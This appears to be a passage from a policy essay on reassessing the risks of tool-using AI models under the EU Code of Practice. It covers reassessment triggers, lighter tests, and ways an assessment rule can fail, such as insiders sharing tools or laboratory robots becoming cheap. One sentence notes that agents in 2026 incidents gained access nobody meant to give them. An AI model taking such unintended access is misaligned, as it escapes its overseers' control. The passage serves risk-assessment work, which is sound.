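This approach combines the strongest parts of the three positions. It starts with the model because the weights and cheap tools can go almost anywhere, but it tests the model in a realistic system. It uses what Narayanan and Kapoor call context to decide which scarce combinations deserve attention. It prevents the opposite mistakes of calling a model safe because its first product has no web access and assuming that everyone who downloads it has a robotic laboratory.

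### When to assess again

The EU Code requires companies to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, additional tools, more computing power during use, changes in how systems use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. New evidence that the original tests were inaccurate also counts.

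For models with perception and tools, the following changes should prompt at least a short reassessment:

- the model gains a new modality, or becomes much better at using one it already has;
- a product gains a new tool, permission or type of memory;
- a better scaffold makes existing tools more useful;
- somebody publishes or steals the weights;
- a scarce tool becomes cheaper, easier to use or available to less carefully checked customers;
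- a human trial or a real incident contradicts the earlier assessment.

Repeating the full assessment after every change would be impractical. If a product gained fifty tools a year and each assessment took three weeks, one year's changes would require 150 weeks of assessment. The Code allows companies to run lighter tests at chosen points and reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid. A sensible light test would be a fixed-model comparison at the stages where the new tool is most likely to help. The assessor should decide in advance how large a gain would require a full reassessment, because an inconvenient result is easier to dismiss if the threshold is set afterwards.

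When a company deliberately changes a model, the Code requires it to update its report on the model, and finish the assessment behind that update, before putting the change on the market. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. Companies must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. A company might take this exception to mean it can ignore a fall in the price of laboratory robots, since its model and product are unchanged.

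Another part of the Code offers a way to prevent this, by requiring companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. One such condition could be that a laboratory service starts accepting automated orders for less than $5,000 from customers it has not checked. Somebody would then have to monitor the market, since the developer of a language model may not otherwise notice such a change.

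### Where the rule fails

Assuming that everyone has the cheap tools can overstate the danger from ordinary users. For example, many participants in the randomised laboratory trial never sent their chatbot a picture. The rule gives an estimate of what a competent and determined user could do, but estimating total harm also requires evidence about how many people would use the tools.

The rule can also understate the danger, because assessors can include only the cheap tools they think of. After release, thousands of users may try combinations that the developer never considered. Outside testers can help, especially if they have time to build their own scaffolds, but they won't find everything. The EU Code calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements in capability, but it doesn't set the margin's size, so companies have to justify their own figure.

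Scarcity also offers little protection against accidental harm, because an honest laboratory may already have the scarce tools. For accidents, the assessor should start with the systems that customers run and give most weight to those systems' permissions. Even that may not be enough, since some of the agents in the 2026 incidents gained access that nobody had meant to give them.

A single insider can also make a scarce tool available to many people. If only one person in 1,000 works at a cloud laboratory, access looks rare, but an employee who runs experiments for others could serve dozens of customers. Counting only the people with direct access would then underestimate how many could benefit from the tool. The assessor has to consider whether somebody could share or sell the tool or its results.

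The most serious failure occurs when a scarce tool becomes cheap after a model's release. If the price of a $16,000 robot halved every two years, it would take eight years to fall to $1,000, which would give assessors plenty of warning. But access can spread much faster, for example if one company starts renting out time on its robots, or if a common software standard lets agents operate instruments that laboratories already own.

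A company that hosts its model can restrict the new connection or check customers more carefully, but nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore test the model with scarce tools that could plausibly become cheap while people are still using it. If the model would be too dangerous with an automated laboratory, the developer needs a better reason than today's price to expect that such laboratories will remain scarce or well guarded for as long as people use the model.
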